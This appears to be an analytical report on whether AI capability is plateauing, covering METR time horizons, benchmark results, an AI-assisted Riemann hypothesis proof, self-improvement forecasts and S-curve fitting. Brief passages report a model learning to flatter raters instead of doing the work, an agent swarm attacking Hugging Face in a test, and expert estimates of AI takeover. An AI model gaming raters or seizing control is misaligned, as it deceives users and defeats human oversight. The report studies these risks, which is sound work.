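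The reports were largely accurate. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and it was expensive to run and worse at hard mathematics than smaller reasoning models. But OpenAI had already found another way to improve its models. It had trained o1, previewed in September 2024, by reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for reaching correct answers, and o1 did better when it spent longer on a problem. A year after the reports, Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (2025) compared the best models METR had tested and found that the 50% time horizon had risen from 41 minutes for o1 to 2 hours 53 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours two months after that. Pretraining had run into difficulty, but this barely affected the overall trend because developers switched methods.

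OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, after its chief executive, Sam Altman, had compared using the model to talking to an expert with a PhD. Many users found it only slightly better than o3, which OpenAI had released in April. On the first day, a fault in the software that chose between GPT-5's fast and slow versions made it seem worse. Marcus called it overdue, overhyped and underwhelming. In the New Yorker, the computer scientist Cal Newport asked whether AI might not get much better than this.

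Users who were disappointed by GPT-5 were right that it was a modest step from o3. But that small improvement was weak evidence about scaling, because Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had used less computing power to train GPT-5 than to train GPT-4.5. Within about seven months, METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks that AI models can complete, rose from three and a half hours to at least 16. By September 2026, Epoch's index of AI capabilities had risen from 150 to 167.

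People misjudged progress partly because the gains were mostly in agents that write software, which few people used. Transformer, citing The Information, reported that average ChatGPT users hardly noticed OpenAI's improvements because existing models already answered their questions well enough. In 2026, Deloitte's Next Futures still reported signs of a plateau, which it attributed to disappointing returns to scale and a shortage of fresh text. However, it called the plateau contested and named reinforcement learning as a possible way forward.

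Three mistaken announcements of a wall in under four years are a good reason to doubt the next one. They are weaker evidence that no wall exists, because continued progress after 2024 depended on a particular technique that works best on problems whose answers a computer can check.

### Tests designed to be hard for AI

The same pattern appears in benchmarks designed to resist existing methods. François Chollet, a longtime critic of the idea that scale is enough, created ARC-AGI to test whether a system can work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. In ARC-AGI-2, the examples are pairs of coloured grids. ARC-AGI-3 replaces them with small games without instructions, and scores a player partly on how few actions it needs compared with a person. FrontierMath Tier 4 consists of research-level mathematics problems that Epoch AI collected from specialists.

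| Test | Best score around launch | Later scores |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | under 5% (March 2025) | 84.6%, Gemini 3 Deep Think (February 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.50%, Claude Opus 4.6 (March 2026) | 30.16%, Claude Opus 5 (July 2026); 62.7%, GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 5% (July 2025) | 97.6%, GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) |

The ARC-AGI scores come from the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests. On the same day that it gave GPT-6 Astra 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, it also gave the model 99.9% using a different harness, the software that connects the model to the game and manages what it remembers between moves. The 62.7% is the figure to compare with other models, because it came from the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every company. The higher score relied on memory features that OpenAI had designed. The 37-point gap is relevant to the view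 that learning on the job is the missing piece, because it suggests that better memory software around a model can make up for some of what the model can't retain.

The FrontierMath figures come from different sets of problems. Epoch launched Tier 4 with 50 problems, later found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and issued a corrected version with 43 in Tier 4. The corrections could account for part of the rise from 5%, but hardly most of it. OpenAI funded the benchmark and had access to many of its problems. According to the Chinese outlet QbitAI, GPT-6 Astra went on to solve the last Tier 4 problem no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

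These results are hard to reconcile with the view that models only handle what resembles their training data, unless "resembles" is defined very broadly. Companies can train on many puzzles like those in ARC-AGI-2, which weakens it as a test of novelty. Previously unsolved problems are a stronger test because their solutions could not have been in the training data.

### The Riemann hypothesis and the checks on it

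In 2026 AI systems began to solve such problems. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* traces the run back to May, when OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture. In September OpenAI said it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that OpenAI used 10,000 AI agents. It also reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster said the agents had followed the route that he and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge, also a mathematician, were already taking. OpenAI denies any wrongdoing. In October it released 706 further results at once.

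On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Claude, Anthropic's model, had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859, is a claim about where a certain function equals zero. The locations of those zeros determine how far the prime numbers can deviate from their expected distribution. Alpöge published about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

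The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors, and two tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's statement. Several proof checkers, written independently and in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a bug in one checker is unlikely to occur in the others. According to Singal's *The Strange, Dark Tale* (2026), one widely shared claim of a flaw has not persuaded the experts.

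Formal recognition will take longer. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* that the Clay Institute still listed the problem as unsolved hours after the announcement. The institute's rules require publication followed by at least two years of scrutiny. Mathematicians don't yet understand the argument, which has since shrunk to about 76,000 lines. Zvi Mowshowitz credits Anthropic and Claude with the shorter version, while Datta (2026), in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*, credits a team of mathematicians.

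In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, Marcus (2026) calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but denies that it means AGI has arrived. Alpöge guided the work for months, and Marcus doubts that current AI could have done it alone. Alpöge's account gives Claude more credit. He says that he guided them to the right analogue of a simplified case, and that Claude then proposed decisive steps and "far outpaced" him near the end.

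Marcus is probably right about AGI, but the need for a human guide doesn't suggest a plateau. In August, Anthropic reported that Claude could improve a related result but not resolve the hypothesis. By November, Claude could resolve it with an expert's help.

The proof also counts against LeCun's argument about compounding errors, which implies that 17 million lines without a fatal error would be practically impossible. Claude could manage it because Lean rejects faulty steps, so errors don't accumulate. This gives some support to Marcus, who has for years recommended something close to this combination of a neural network and a strict symbolic checker.

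### What happens where nothing checks the answer

The best current argument for levelling off is that reinforcement learning may work well only on tasks where a program can check the answers. On those tasks, a company can have a model attempt a problem thousands of times, keep the attempts that pass and train the model to make similar ones more likely. Computing power is then the main limit on how much the model can practise. No program can verify that a business strategy, a novel or a piece of advice is good, so developers have to use ratings by people or by other models, and a model can learn to please the rater instead of doing the work well. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made it excessively flattering, a fault the company blamed partly on the extra weight it had given to users' thumbs-up ratings. If reinforcement learning does depend on such checks and pretraining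 now yields less, progress could continue in mathematics and code while it flattens elsewhere.

Alpöge's project is a small example. Claude helped to produce a correct proof, which Lean could test, but the attempt to explain it clearly to human readers, which Lean could not test, failed. The explanation ran to more than 250,000 pages, and The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* quotes Alpöge calling it an "unreadable travesty of slop". The comparison isn't quite fair, since nobody knows how short a good explanation could be. Still, METR's staff found the same weakness in a different field when they judged that none of the evaluations designed by models were useful.

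Evidence from creative writing is more mixed. Mowshowitz wrote in late November that models were still remarkably bad at it. He quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper, who has been trying to get them to write detective fiction. She finds that they do better when told to predict the next scene of an existing book than when asked to write one, because a request to write brings out their worst habits. If she is right, the models learned more about good prose in pretraining than they normally show, and their later training is at fault. That would be easier to fix than a missing ability. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, already thinks Google's Gemini Neon writes very well.

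People who fear rapid progress accept part of this argument. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about dangerous AI for decades, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", as Mowshowitz quotes him in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. He and the sceptics disagree about how much that includes. Many jobs are partly testable. For example, a program can confirm that the cases cited in a legal brief exist and that the quotations are accurate, even though it can't judge whether the brief is persuasive. Skills learned on checkable problems, such as noticing one's own mistakes, may carry over to other work. How far they carry over will determine whether the argument supports a plateau or only slower progress on some tasks.

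Nearly all existing benchmarks have checkable answers, so they can't show whether progress is levelling off in work that has none. A better test would give successive models the same new assignments every six months, in fields such as strategy, teaching and long-form writing, and have experts compare the results without knowing which model produced them. If new models stopped beating old ones for two years or so while scores in mathematics and code kept rising, the sceptics would have strong evidence. If progress stopped in both kinds of work, a shortage of computing power or money would be a likelier cause.

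The test would have to be large. With 400 comparisons, the margin of error on a win rate near 50% is about five percentage points either way, so a new model that truly wins 53% of the time could look like one that hasn't improved. The test would also have to include work by good human professionals. Experts may stop seeing a difference between two models because the newer one is no better, or because both are too good for the experts to judge. If the experts still clearly preferred the professionals' work, the first explanation would be much more likely.

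Learning on the job should be tested separately. An employer could keep a model in the same role for eight weeks, give it the notes and corrections a new employee would get, and compare its first week with its last. If several generations of models improved as little in that time as today's do, while employees in the same role improved a lot, the limitation Patel describes would look lasting.

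## The case for continued or accelerating progress

Forecasters who expect no plateau hold one of two views. Some expect AI to keep improving at about its recent pace because companies keep investing more in it. Others expect progress to speed up because AI systems are taking over the research that improves AI. A person can hold the first view and reject the second. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he saw AI "continuing to progress", possibly faster, but was not concerned by AI companies' talk of self-improvement.

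### Extending the trend

People who expect progress to continue point to growing inputs. Each year companies train models on more chips, and researchers find algorithms that get the same result with less computing. Multiplying these two gains gives the growth in effective compute. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. Suppose, for illustration, that effective compute grows tenfold a year and each tenfold increase adds 14 points. The score then rises in a straight line while effective compute multiplies by 10,000 in four years.

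Even this steady forecast implies a lot of change. The best score would rise by 56 points in four years, compared with 41 from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that models had gone in four years from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

The weakness of this view is that equal gains in capability require ever larger inputs. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that each unit of AI progress costs more than the last. Epoch AI has studied whether the supply of chips, power, data and money can keep growing until 2030. If it can't, progress will slow unless something else makes up the difference.

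### What changes if AI does the research

In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was getting better at building the next generation of AI.

Progress could accelerate through a feedback loop, which Rodriguez describes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*: a company that hands coding and experiments to its AI gets its next model sooner, and that model does more of the work, so the one after it arrives sooner still. The end point is recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* said the trend leads to RSI "given enough compute", but also called RSI "not inevitable".

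Whether AI-driven research keeps accelerating depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find. In a hypothetical case, the first generation of AI takes six months to develop and each generation makes research 1.5 times as fast. If each improvement needs 1.2 times as much work as the last, the second generation takes 4.8 months and the third 3.8. Mathematically, an endless series of generations would fit into 30 months, so in practice progress would accelerate until it reached some physical limit. If each improvement needs 1.8 times as much work, the generations take 6 months, then 7.2, then 8.6, so progress slows even though the researchers keep getting faster. Garicano and Imas think ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes runaway progress less likely.

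The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, has built this reasoning into a model with three stages. In the first, AI takes over coding. This stage ends with what the group calls an Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group explained in August that the original model used METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute building one would take.

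In the second stage, AI acquires research taste, the judgement of which experiments are worth running and what their results mean. Faster coding is of limited use once a company runs short of chips for experiments, but better taste lets the company learn more from each experiment. In the third stage, AI does the research itself. Each better algorithm raises effective compute without new chips, and the more capable AI that results finds the next algorithm faster.

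### The forecast for 2027

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 November 2026, gives the group's new forecasts for two milestones. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) exists roughly when a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the best human researchers without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work.

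Every member of the group now expects SAR to arrive in 2027, assuming "no substantial deliberate slowdown", and their probabilities for TED-AI before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish member, previously gave SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Eli Lifland's forecast has moved further, from a median of about 2030 to 2027.

The biggest reason was METR's report of 5 November on Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase. From this the group calculated a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, which put events five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a large speed-up by November had been under 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model.

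Speeding up overall progress 1.7 times is a much bigger change than making staff 1.7 times as productive, because progress also depends on chips. If half of all progress came from adding chips, and AI didn't speed up that half, the other half would have to go 2.4 times as fast for overall progress to go 1.7 times as fast.

The group then estimated the arrival of SAR in several ways.

| Method | Date for SAR |
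|---|---|
| Extend recent gains in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of how much AI raises their productivity, as an exponential | mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Extend the growing research speed-up from each ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Apply a toy model by the researcher Tom Davidson | some time in 2027 |
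| Run the full model and keep the runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 (median) |

The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the methods rely on recent data from a single company, and an error in that data would shift several dates together. Davidson's model predicts superintelligence within about a year if better software can produce runaway progress without more chips, and much of the debate is about whether it can.

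The February date is the least reliable. It comes from keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate, and few do. Those runs are at the fast extreme of a model whose predictions had just been far off, and the group hasn't settled on an explanation for the error. When the group also required the runs to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the predicted date moved later.

### Christiano, Cotra and Amodei

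Paul Christiano, who helped invent a training method that made ChatGPT possible, sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but speaks only for himself. He said in a November lecture that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, in which AI systems pursue their own goals and people can no longer stop them (Christiano, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). He saw meaningful risk even in the next six to 12 months, although much of it lay further out. If developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could, he would put the chance of takeover at roughly 50%.

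Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes Patel's summary of Christiano's capability forecast, which gives a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. Christiano said that no quantitative model or set of past cases produces such figures, so any number is a subjective opinion.

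Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year, Mother Jones reported. She was describing where a simple extrapolation leads. According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, she also concluded from her colleagues' report that Anthropic appeared to have crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which is two years of progress in one year. In August, Anthropic had said it did not believe its models had reached that threshold.

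In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. In his September essay, Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the danger, if researchers spent it on safety.

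These views are far from a consensus. Mother Jones called the idea of a government being overthrown by next May an outlier, and noted that most people who fear such disasters expect them in a few years, not a few months. The alarmed statements made in one month came from a small circle (Christiano and Cotra are married), so they are not independent findings. Outside that circle, the computer scientist Mark Riedl complained of a "hype train" around self-improvement. Zvi Mowshowitz, who shares the fears, puts the chance of SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and thinks some people now wrongly treat superintelligence that year as the default.

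Patel's forecast is also later than the AI Futures Project's. In The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap*, he predicts that AI will be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030.

### What the critics dispute

The first complaint is that outsiders can't check the central evidence. Anthropic kept most of the evidence METR had found most convincing out of the public report. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said the material could have helped competitors. He also said AI was speeding up the company's research, but it was "hard to say exactly how much". Two weeks later, OpenAI released more detailed data about itself and found only a small increase in its rate of progress on a similar measure.

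METR's defenders can point out that the result surprised people who knew the subject. Mowshowitz notes that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Their surprise makes wishful reading of the data less likely. But others still can't repeat the analysis, and Cotra herself says the debate urgently needs more and better evidence.

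The data also cover only a short period, which limits the conclusions they can support. METR would not have been surprised by a true overall speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the speed-up from AI alone is between about 1.2 and 2.6 times. The low end is what Greenblatt expected before the report, and would hardly justify moving a forecast by years.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, also doubts the 80%. He had largely endorsed METR's findings in an earlier explainer, but now thinks extra computing power for experiments is a likely cause of the acceleration. METR ruled out only faster growth in the computing power used for training. If he is right, part of the speed-up comes from ordinary spending and will last only as long as that spending keeps rising.

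Lifland and colleagues concede that they published in a hurry and may have made errors, but consider it "very unlikely" that these undermine the main conclusions. They also stress that their straight-line estimate reaches SAR in 2027 without assuming that automation speeds up progress any further. This is a fair answer to critics who accuse them of assuming an explosion, but the estimate could still be wrong if METR mismeasured the recent pace, since it starts from that pace.

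Patel replies more generally that models went from unreliable four-digit addition in 2023 to what he counts as solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. He thinks AI research resembles mathematics because both contain many overlooked improvements that a persistent and capable worker could find. The comparison is good for small software changes that a computer can test in minutes. It is weaker for ideas that can only be tested in a large training run, because those tests take weeks and a lot of computing power, while checking a proof takes little. Naam's complaint that benchmarks overstate how well models do real research also applies.

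The milestones are also hard to observe. SAR depends on a choice that no company will face, between all its AI and the best human researchers working without AI. No benchmark covers "virtually all tasks" either. Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027 was similarly hard to test, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to restate it in falsifiable terms before assessing it.

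The AI Futures Project has at least published definitions, and its definition of a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) could be tested approximately. A company could give an AI-only team and a team of experts without AI the same research problems and the same chips for three months, then have outsiders judge the results. The test would be expensive, but much better than discovering by accident that AI had reached this level.

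Tadepalli's other objection is to the step from SAR to TED-AI. An AI that excels at AI research may still lack data from law, medicine or management. Mowshowitz and the AI Futures Project expect a SAR to close this gap quickly by building better AI. They may be right, but METR studied nothing that bears on the question, so the 35% to 65% rests on an assumption that the SAR forecast doesn't need.

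### If 2027 and 2028 pass without the milestones

In *AI #194*, Zvi Mowshowitz warns against calling these forecasters discredited if 2027 turns out to be an ordinary year. He thinks they should lose about as much credibility as the forecaster Nate Silver would have lost if Hillary Clinton had won in 2016, when Silver gave Donald Trump a real chance and others gave him almost none. The comparison is fair to Mowshowitz and Christiano, who both put their 2027 scenarios below even odds, but too generous to the AI Futures Project, which calls SAR in 2027 likely.

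Suppose one forecaster gives SAR a 70% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and 85% by the end of 2028, while a sceptic gives it 5% and 15%. If SAR has not arrived by the end of 2027, the sceptic will have given that outcome a 95% chance and the other forecaster 30%, so the evidence will favour the sceptic by about three to one. If it has not arrived by the end of 2028, the ratio will be 85% to 15%, or nearly six to one. That should change minds, although it would not prove that SAR is decades away. TED-AI failing to appear in 2027 would count very little against the group, since its members consider that about as likely as not.

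A deliberate slowdown would cancel the test, so it matters how large a slowdown must be to count. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's call in September, but Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump opposed it, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed legal speed limits on self-improvement but called a full pause infeasible and undesirable.

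Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. It has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* (2026). Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day wait absurdly short. He assumes that six more generations of Claude would complete the process, so the waits would total 12 weeks. Delays of that size might explain a milestone slipping from late 2027 into 2028, but not one still unmet at the end of 2028, though a year-long industry-wide pause could.

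The group would have to give up different claims depending on how the forecast failed. If the speed-up at Anthropic faded while the company kept adding chips, the feedback loop would look weak, and the group would have to accept that improvements get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them. If SAR arrived and TED-AI didn't follow, Tadepalli's bottleneck would be the likely reason. The people who extend the trend would have nothing to concede if the capabilities index kept rising by about 14 points a year, but their case would be much weaker if the index flattened while effective compute kept growing.

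## Whether the trend is an exponential or the start of an S-curve

Nothing grows exponentially forever, so AI capability will level off eventually. People who extend the trend and people who expect a plateau disagree about whether it will level off soon enough to matter by the mid-2030s. Both groups mostly argue from METR's chart of time horizons, which can't settle the question by itself.

### Why an S-curve is hard to see coming

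The usual formula for an S-curve, or sigmoid, is the logistic function:

f(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t0)))

Here f(t) is the quantity, such as the time horizon in hours, at time t, and L is the ceiling it approaches. The number k sets how fast the quantity grows at first. The date t0 is the inflection point, where the curve has reached half its ceiling and stops getting steeper.

Long before t0, the term with e is so large that adding 1 to it makes hardly any difference. The curve is then almost the same as the exponential

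g(t) = L e^(k(t − t0))

which doubles every 0.69/k units of time. Dividing f by g gives 1 / (1 + e^(k(t − t0))), and dividing f by L gives e^(k(t − t0)) / (1 + e^(k(t − t0))). These two fractions add up to 1, so

1 − f/g = f/L

The S-curve falls below its matching exponential by a percentage equal to the share of the ceiling it has reached. At 10% of the ceiling, it is 10% below the exponential, or about 0.15 of a doubling. For comparison, METR's 95% interval for GPT-5's time horizon runs from 117 to 480 minutes, a range of about two doublings.

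The growth rate drops by the same fraction. The table follows an S-curve that starts with a doubling time of four months. An exponential with that doubling time would grow eightfold every year.

| Share of ceiling reached | Distance below the exponential | Doubling time at that moment | Growth over the next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 doublings | 4.0 months | 7.5-fold |
| 10% | 0.15 doublings | 4.4 months | 4.7-fold |
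| 25% | 0.42 doublings | 5.3 months | 2.9-fold |
| 50% | 1 doubling | 8 months | 1.8-fold |
| 90% | 3.3 doublings | 40 months | 1.1-fold |

This curve takes only about 13 months to rise from 10% of its ceiling to 50%. A forecaster could see a nearly perfect exponential one winter and find by the next that the curve can double only once more.

GPT-5's interval makes the problem look somewhat worse than it is. METR tests models on mostly the same tasks, so if those tasks are unusually easy, every model's horizon comes out too high and the slope hardly changes. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis while allowing for errors in the human completion times. A systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A slowdown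 should therefore show up in the slope well before it shows up in any single model's score. Confirming it would still take several models, and by then the curve could be well on its way to the ceiling.

### An S-curve fitted to METR's data

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that growth had already begun to slow. They fitted a logistic curve to METR's time horizons for 15 models, each among the best when it came out, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point fell on 6 June 2025. METR had also fitted a sigmoid, but found an inflection point far in the future.

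The result depends heavily on how one measures error. METR fits its exponential to the logarithm of the horizon, so a 10% error counts the same for a model with a five-minute horizon as for one with a two-hour horizon. Ge and colleagues minimised the squared error in the horizon itself, which makes a 10% error on the two-hour model count 576 times as much. The last few models therefore largely determine the curve, and their horizons had grown in roughly a straight line. The sigmoid's error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, but only the sigmoid had been chosen to minimise that number. Ge and colleagues concede that the comparison is unfair and that they judged every curve on the same data used to fit it.

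A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point, so locating that point gives an estimate of the ceiling. In METR's original results, o3 (April 2025) had a horizon of 94 minutes and Grok 4 (July 2025) had a horizon of 109 minutes. If the inflection point was at about 100 minutes, the ceiling was around three and a half hours.

Ge and colleagues also built a model with two parts:

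horizon = γ1 × base × (1 + γ2 × reasoning)

Base is what a model can do without reasoning, reasoning is the contribution from training it to work through problems step by step, and γ1 and γ2 are constants. Base and reasoning each follow their own S-curve. The fit put the inflection point for base ability in November 2024 and the one for reasoning in June 2026. On this account, reasoning became the main source of progress just as gains from larger models were running out, and overall progress would soon flatten without another breakthrough of similar size. The paper leaves experts in the field to judge how likely such a breakthrough is.

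The authors wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were. They wrote that they were not trying "to establish a rigorous forecast of our own", and that they considered continued exponential growth plausible. The title of the later conference version, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, is too strong for this modest aim.

The next models exceeded the simple curve's ceiling. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes. The estimate fell to 7 hours 11 minutes when METR excluded publicly available tasks, mainly because the model had done very well on a few long ones. METR had also changed its task suite since the data in the paper, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. Adjusting the lower figure for an increase of that size still gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of over four and a half hours. Claude Mythos Preview later reached at least 16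 hours.

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, published in May, Scott Alexander (2026), who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, gave the paper first place in a mock hall of fame for people who see an S-curve too early. The runners-up were official forecasters who kept expecting the growth of solar power to level off, and United Nations demographers who did the same with falling birth rates. Alexander agrees that every exponential eventually flattens, but he argues that nobody can tell from this when it will happen, and that people tend to assume the bend is happening now.

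He is right about the simple curve. The two-part model has to be judged separately, because its forecast stayed close to METR's seven-month exponential until about July 2026. But that exponential was also too low. Doubling every seven months from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 2 hours 53 minutes gives only about six hours by July. The models of early 2026 were therefore evidence against both the old exponential and the early plateau, and forecasters on both sides had to refit their curves. An S-curve with a much higher ceiling would still fit all the data points.

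*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a Bayesian reanalysis posted online, makes the same point more systematically. It fitted four curve shapes to METR's data up to GPT-5.2. All four fit about equally well, but they gave very different average dates for reaching a 50% horizon of one month.

| Shape of the trend | One-month horizon |
|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 |
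| Power law, in practice faster than exponential | January 2028 |
| Quadratic, faster than exponential | November 2027 |
| Levelling off | almost never |

A METR researcher replied that the data go back to 2019, and guessed that an exponential or something slightly faster would fit the whole period best. The author then added the older models and got much the same result, with a visible kink that no single smooth curve fit well.

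### When one method runs out

Most arguments for a nearby ceiling concern a particular method, such as training on ever more text. Even if such an argument is right about the method, the field can keep improving if new methods arrive. Suppose a new method takes off every year, and each eventually makes the horizon eight times as long before its gains stop. Eightfold is three doublings, so the horizon doubles every four months on average for as long as new methods keep arriving. If their contributions overlap enough, the total looks like a straight line on a logarithmic chart.

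Alexander's example is the airspeed record, which rose through three or four generations of technology, including propellers and turbojets. Engineers improved each generation until it reached its limits, and then a better one replaced it. This supports the optimists, but the example also shows that a series of S-curves can end because the next step costs more than it is worth. The last generation peaked at about 3,500 kilometres an hour, nobody was willing to pay for a successor, and the record still stands.

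Ge and colleagues prove a theorem about growth when no new methods arrive. They multiply n S-curves whose inflection points are evenly spaced in time. Before the first inflection point, the product grows like e^(nx), where x is time. The growth rate then falls by about one each time a component levels off, so with five components it drops from five to zero in five steps. Growth from a fixed set of methods therefore keeps slowing. METR's doubling time got shorter after 2023, so if this model is right, something new must have arrived, and reasoning is the obvious candidate. The fitted two-part model allows for this by including a reasoning component only for AI models trained to reason.

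The forecast then depends on how often researchers find methods as useful as reasoning. The switch to reinforcement learning in 2024 shows that a new method can arrive in time, but one example is very weak evidence of how often this happens.

There is also reason to expect the fast pace since 2024 to be temporary, even if reinforcement learning keeps working. A company that spends 1% of its computing power on reinforcement learning can increase that amount tenfold with little effect on its overall budget, but a company that already spends half can't. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* used this argument in early 2026 to predict a return to slower growth that year or the next. The measurements published in November didn't show a slowdown, but 2027 will be a better test.

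### How long do unexplained trends last?

Alexander thinks the best way to predict the end of a trend is to understand what causes it. Epidemiologists can forecast when an outbreak will slow because they know how the disease spreads and how many people are left to infect. Nobody understands AI progress that well. For people who don't trust existing models of it, Alexander suggests Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that a trend of unknown cause will probably continue for about as long as it has already lasted.

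Someone observing a trend is unlikely to have arrived right at its end. A geyser that last erupted 100,000 years ago is very unlikely to erupt in the next hour, but one that erupted ten minutes ago is quite likely to. In the simplest version of this reasoning, a trend that has lasted T years has a T / (T + s) chance of lasting at least s more. Alexander dates the AI trend from 2019, which made it seven years old. That gives it an even chance of lasting another seven years and a 22% chance of ending within two.

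The rule's estimate depends on the start date one chooses. By December 2026 the trend since 2019 is nearly eight years old, so it has about a two in three chance of lasting another four. The faster trend that began around 2024 is about three years old, so its chance of lasting another four is only 43%. Anyone who uses the rule to argue that a four-month doubling time will last until 2030 has to explain why the 2019 start date applies to the faster trend.

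The rule also assumes that people look at a trend at a random point, but in practice they start asking whether it will last once it has become spectacular or when it seems to be faltering. And the rule predicts when a trend will change, but not whether it will speed up or slow down. The seven-month trend in METR's data sped up after about five years.

Alexander admits he doesn't know what the probability distribution behind his 22% means for AI. The rule is useful against people who are confident that progress will stop next year but can't say why. It is a poor substitute for looking at chips, power and money, which forecasters know a fair amount about.

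### The start date and the forecast for 2030

The choice of starting point affects the slope even more than it affects Lindy's law, as METR's January 2026 doubling times showed. *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard* reports a later fit to 26 models, with doubling times of 188 days since 2019 and 129 days since 2023. These are almost the same as the January figures for the two longer periods.

The next table extends METR's January figures four years forward, starting from a 16-hour horizon in April 2026 and counting 2,000 hours as a year of work.

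| Trend measured from | Doubling time | Growth over four years | Horizon in April 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | 170-fold | 1.4 years of work |
| 2023 | 130.8 days | 2,300-fold | 18 years of work |
| 2024 | 88.6 days | 92,000-fold | 740 years of work |

The longest forecast is more than 500 times the shortest, even though all three assume that growth stays exponential. An error of this size matters more than whether today's figure is 12 or 16 hours. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an explainer from May, sensibly advises policymakers to watch the slope more than the latest point.

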